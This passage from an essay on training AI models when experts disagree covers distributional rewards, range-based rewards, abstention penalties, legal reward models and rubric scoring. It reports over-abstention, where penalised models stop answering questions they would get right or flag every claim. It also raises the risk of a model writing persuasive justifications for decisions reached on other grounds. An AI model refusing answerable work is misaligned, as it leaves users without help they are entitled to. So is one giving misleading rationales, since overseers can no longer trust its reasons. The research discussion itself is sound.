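Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the means into a probability. If A's mean is one point higher and both standard deviations are 0.5, about 92% of raters should prefer A. If both are 2, only about 64% should. The developer can infer from a wide spread that something missing from the data, such as the rater's outlook, affects the score.

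The spread can also change the reward. A cautious developer could set an answer's reward to the score it exceeds 99% of the time, instead of its mean score. An answer with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 would then receive −3.65, while a less disputed answer with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 would receive −0.66.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a data set in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The reward models' training data didn't show which criterion each rater had used. The researchers then tested the models on jailbreaks, requests that trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model ranked the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. For a model that learned a range of scores, the rate was 32.1% when it ranked answers by their mean score and 13.4% when it used the cautious score.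 With the cautious score, its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66.2%, slightly below the ordinary model's 68.2%. The researchers didn't train a chatbot with these reward models.

Rewarding the low end of the range gives great influence to whoever objects most strongly. This is reasonable when the objection is that an answer helps someone build a weapon, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Rewarding the low end also gives no guidance when every option has strong opponents. If 60% of judges would grant a claim and the rest would refuse it, both verdicts have the lowest possible score at the low end.

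### Accepting a range of answers

A developer who wants to reward every answer the standard permits, as Hart's view of the law suggests, has to set a range. In the Second Circuit's extortion case, the developer could give full reward to any sentence from 8 to 15 years, which would cover roughly the middle half of the judges. The reward that Chen and colleagues used for Chinese prison terms also accepts a range, but its fixed intervals don't depend on how much judges disagree about the case.

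The reward doesn't affect which sentence the model favors within the range. A model that initially favored 15 years would keep favoring it, and its users might think it had learned this from judges. The width of the range is also hard to set. A range from 3 to 20 years would include every judge's sentence, but the model would learn very little from it.

When there are only two possible verdicts, the developer needs a cutoff, such as accepting any verdict that at least 20% of experts would give. Both verdicts would then earn full reward in a 60–40 case. But if the developer asks only five experts, there is about a one in three chance (0.8⁵ = 0.33) that none of them will give a verdict that 20% of their profession supports, and the model would then be penalized for a legitimate minority view. With ten experts, the chance is about one in nine.

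Another option is to keep the majority's answer as the label but learn less from disputed cases. A natural weight is the majority's share minus the minority's, which is 0.2 for a 60–40 split and 0.98 for 99–1. Multiplying the reward by this weight has no effect under GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it, so the developer has to multiply the advantage instead. If two of eight answers match a 60–40 majority, the advantage of each falls from +1.73 to +0.35, which is also its average advantage when a randomly chosen judge supplies the label. The model still moves toward always giving the majority's answer, but more slowly.

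*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes earlier methods that make smaller updates when raters disagree widely, and warns that any method with a single final score can oversimplify real differences of opinion. Liu and colleagues used an extreme version of those earlier methods, a filter that drops answers on which two AI graders disagree.

Weighting labels by agreement makes sense if the disputed ones are mostly mistakes. Otherwise, the model learns least about the cases where guidance matters most, such as the answers about suicide that the three psychiatrists disagreed about.

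### Paying the model to flag a dispute

A model could also decline to give a verdict and say that experts disagree. Suppose that a matching verdict earns 1, a verdict that doesn't match earns −λ and flagging a dispute earns s. If a share p of experts would give the model's preferred verdict, giving it earns p − λ × (1 − p) on average. This is more than s when:

p > (λ + s) / (1 + λ)

| Verdict that doesn't match | Flagging a dispute | Share needed to give a verdict | Best choice in a 60–40 case |
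|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 50% | Verdict |
| −1 | 0.5 | 75% | Flag |
| −4 | 0 | 80% | Flag |
| −1 | −0.5 | 25% | Verdict |

A common reward scheme in research on factual questions gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this fixes the confidence threshold for answering at 50%. With only two possible verdicts, at least half the experts always support the more common one, so a model that knew the split would never gain by flagging a dispute. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the 1 and −1 but makes the reward for declining adjustable, and tests this on medical examination questions.

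The labels must also be individual experts' verdicts. If the answer key records only the majority verdict, a model that detects a 60–40 split can still match the key every time, so even a very large penalty for mistakes won't train it to flag the disagreement.

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) first told eleven leading models that wrong answers carried a penalty of up to 100 points. The models typically declined to answer less than 1% of the time and still got more than 10% of answers wrong. The researchers then trained a small model on logic puzzles with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers. Its wrong answers fell from about 15% to below 2%, and it declined about 60% of the harder puzzles but only 10% of the easier ones. On mathematics problems, raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut another model's wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, and the model declined 34% of the problems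 at the higher penalty.

The puzzle model stopped answering altogether when the penalty was 20. *KARL* (2026) reports a similar collapse with fixed rewards, and Che and colleagues explain how it can happen. If answering every question would lose points on average, training makes the model less likely to answer in general, even when it would be right. In their test, a model that would have been right at least 94% of the time on a set of trivia questions almost stopped answering them within ten training steps.

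Disputed cases can easily create these conditions. In the earlier example of 100 asylum claims, even the best possible answers match only 85.5% of verdicts. With a penalty of 9, the model would lose an average of 0.45 points per claim by answering them all, so it might learn to flag every claim, including the 50 on which 99% of judges agree.

GRPO adds another problem when verdicts are rare. Suppose one of eight attempts gives a verdict and the other seven flag a dispute and receive a reward of 0. The verdict's advantage is +2.65 if it matches and −2.65 if it doesn't, whether the penalty for a mismatch is 1 or 9. The model therefore learns to give a verdict when the chance of a match is above 50%, whatever threshold the developer intended.

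Che and colleagues recommend that the model always answer in training and state its confidence, which a proper scoring rule rewards. The developer applies the threshold only after training, so a hospital and a court can use the same model with different thresholds. In their experiment, this method raised the share of questions answered from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. However, Mohamadi and colleagues found that models trained to decline scored better on mathematics than a model trained to state its confidence, whenever wrong answers carried a penalty. They used a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which avoids the shifted threshold.

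### A legal reward model that prefers caution

Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to law in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*. They took 100 expert-written questions about a handbook on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. For each question, they assembled six sets of ten passages from the handbook, and only three of the sets included the passage with the answer. Four language models answered each question from each set, and an AI grader labeled the 2,400 responses. If the passage with the answer was missing, declining to answer ranked above any attempt. If it was present, any attempt ranked above declining, and the grader's labels for faithfulness, correctness and completeness determined the ranking among attempts.

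Training on these preferences at first only slightly improved how often a model with 8 billion parameters picked the better response, from 59.3% to 61.9%. Refusals are usually much shorter than answers, so length interfered with the comparison. After the researchers rewrote responses to similar lengths and added general, non-legal examples, the figure rose to 84.9%. The trained model also did better on questions about US housing law (70.4%, up from 54.2%), but improved only slightly on bar exam questions, which involve competing legal conclusions.

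This reward model learns to prefer caution when evidence is missing, which is different from recognizing a dispute. Two lawyers can read the same passage and disagree about what it means. Under Franzone and colleagues' rules, a response that declined to choose between their readings would rank below any attempt at an answer, and the grader would check that attempt against a single reference answer. No lawyers checked the grader's labels, and the researchers didn't test whether the reward model improves the answers another model writes. Teaching a model to recognize disputes would require questions on which several lawyers had read the same passages and disagreed, and a preference for responses that describe the disagreement accurately.

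### Rewarding the reasons

A reward function can also score the argument instead of the verdict, using a rubric that lists the relevant considerations. Suppose an asylum file raises five equally important issues, including gaps in the applicant's story and reports from the country of origin. A refusal that deals properly with four of them earns 0.8, and a grant that deals properly with two earns 0.4, even if the judge on record granted the claim. Two well-argued but opposite answers can therefore both earn a high reward. This fits Dworkin's view that the quality of the argument matters.

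Whoever lists the considerations then has great influence. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) examines MoReBench, a test for which philosophers wrote 10 to 30 criteria for analyzing each moral dilemma. Leading models' answers typically satisfied 60% to 75% of the criteria. But when Zhu and Lazar asked three of these models to write criteria themselves, the models' lists covered 84% to 89% of what the philosophers had included. In a comparison of eleven models on 100 dilemmas, considerations that appeared only in the models' lists outnumbered those that appeared only in the philosophers' lists by more than two to one.

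This suggests that one expert's list omits many relevant points, and a model that raises an omitted point earns nothing for it. It doesn't prove that the models reason better than philosophers, because long lists include more points. The wording of the lists also affects scores. Zhu and Lazar found that 44% of the philosophers' lists broke the test's rule that criteria should be general, and rewriting them raised models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

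This design would be most useful if experts agreed more about reasons than about verdicts, and some earlier results suggest that they do. Experts who checked the financial and legal criteria in *PRBench* accepted nearly all of them, although accepting someone else's criterion is easier than thinking of it. In the 1981 sentencing study, much of the disagreement came from judges who gave different weight to the same facts, so they may have shared a list of considerations and differed over their importance. But the researchers had chosen those facts. A direct test would give experts well-written arguments for both verdicts and compare how closely they agree on the quality of the arguments with how closely they agree on the outcome.

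Even if experts agree on reasons, the reward has to depend in some way on the verdict, or a model could discuss every issue sensibly, reach an absurd conclusion and still be rewarded. A developer could withhold the reward for reasons unless at least some experts would give the model's verdict. Written reasons can also mislead, as the judges' opinions did in the war crimes appeal. A model rewarded for arguing as those judges did might learn to write convincing justifications for decisions it reached on other grounds.

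### Action, bad views and cost

A chatbot talking to a suicidal user can't wait for psychiatrists to agree, and telling the user that experts disagree may do harm. In the formula for flagging, that harm is a negative payoff. If the penalty for flagging is half the penalty for a wrong answer, the model should always pick one of two replies, however evenly experts split. Training the model on how experts split is still useful, because the developer can then choose the reply by an openly stated rule, such as avoiding any reply that at least a quarter of psychiatrists consider dangerous. Someone has to choose that rule, but changing it doesn't require retraining the model.

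Representing every view can also make bad ones look respectable. If a tenth of judges refuse claims out of prejudice against the applicant's nationality, an accurate forecast includes their refusals, and a reader may take the figure as a measure of legal doubt. Bad views can even win. In Freedman's experiment, juries drawn equally from the three centuries voted on gender equality, and the reply that the sixteenth-century jurors favored usually won under two of the four voting rules. Those jurors were a minority, but they agreed with one another far more than the others did. A developer can leave out experts whose views are indefensible, but must judge which views those are. Publishing the panel and the reasons for each exclusion at least lets others challenge those decisions.

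The designs differ in how many judgments they need. A proper scoring rule can work with one verdict per file, while jury learning drew on more than half a million ratings. Freedman cites research in which ten comparisons were enough to model a new rater, but only after the system had learned its shared reward functions from a much larger group. Experts' time is expensive, so a developer would do well to find out what kind of disagreement they have before paying for a design that preserves it. If 20 judges each read the same 100 files twice, the 4,000 verdicts would show how consistent each judge is and how far the judges divide into camps. Researchers collected about as many verdicts in their 1979 interviews with federal judges.
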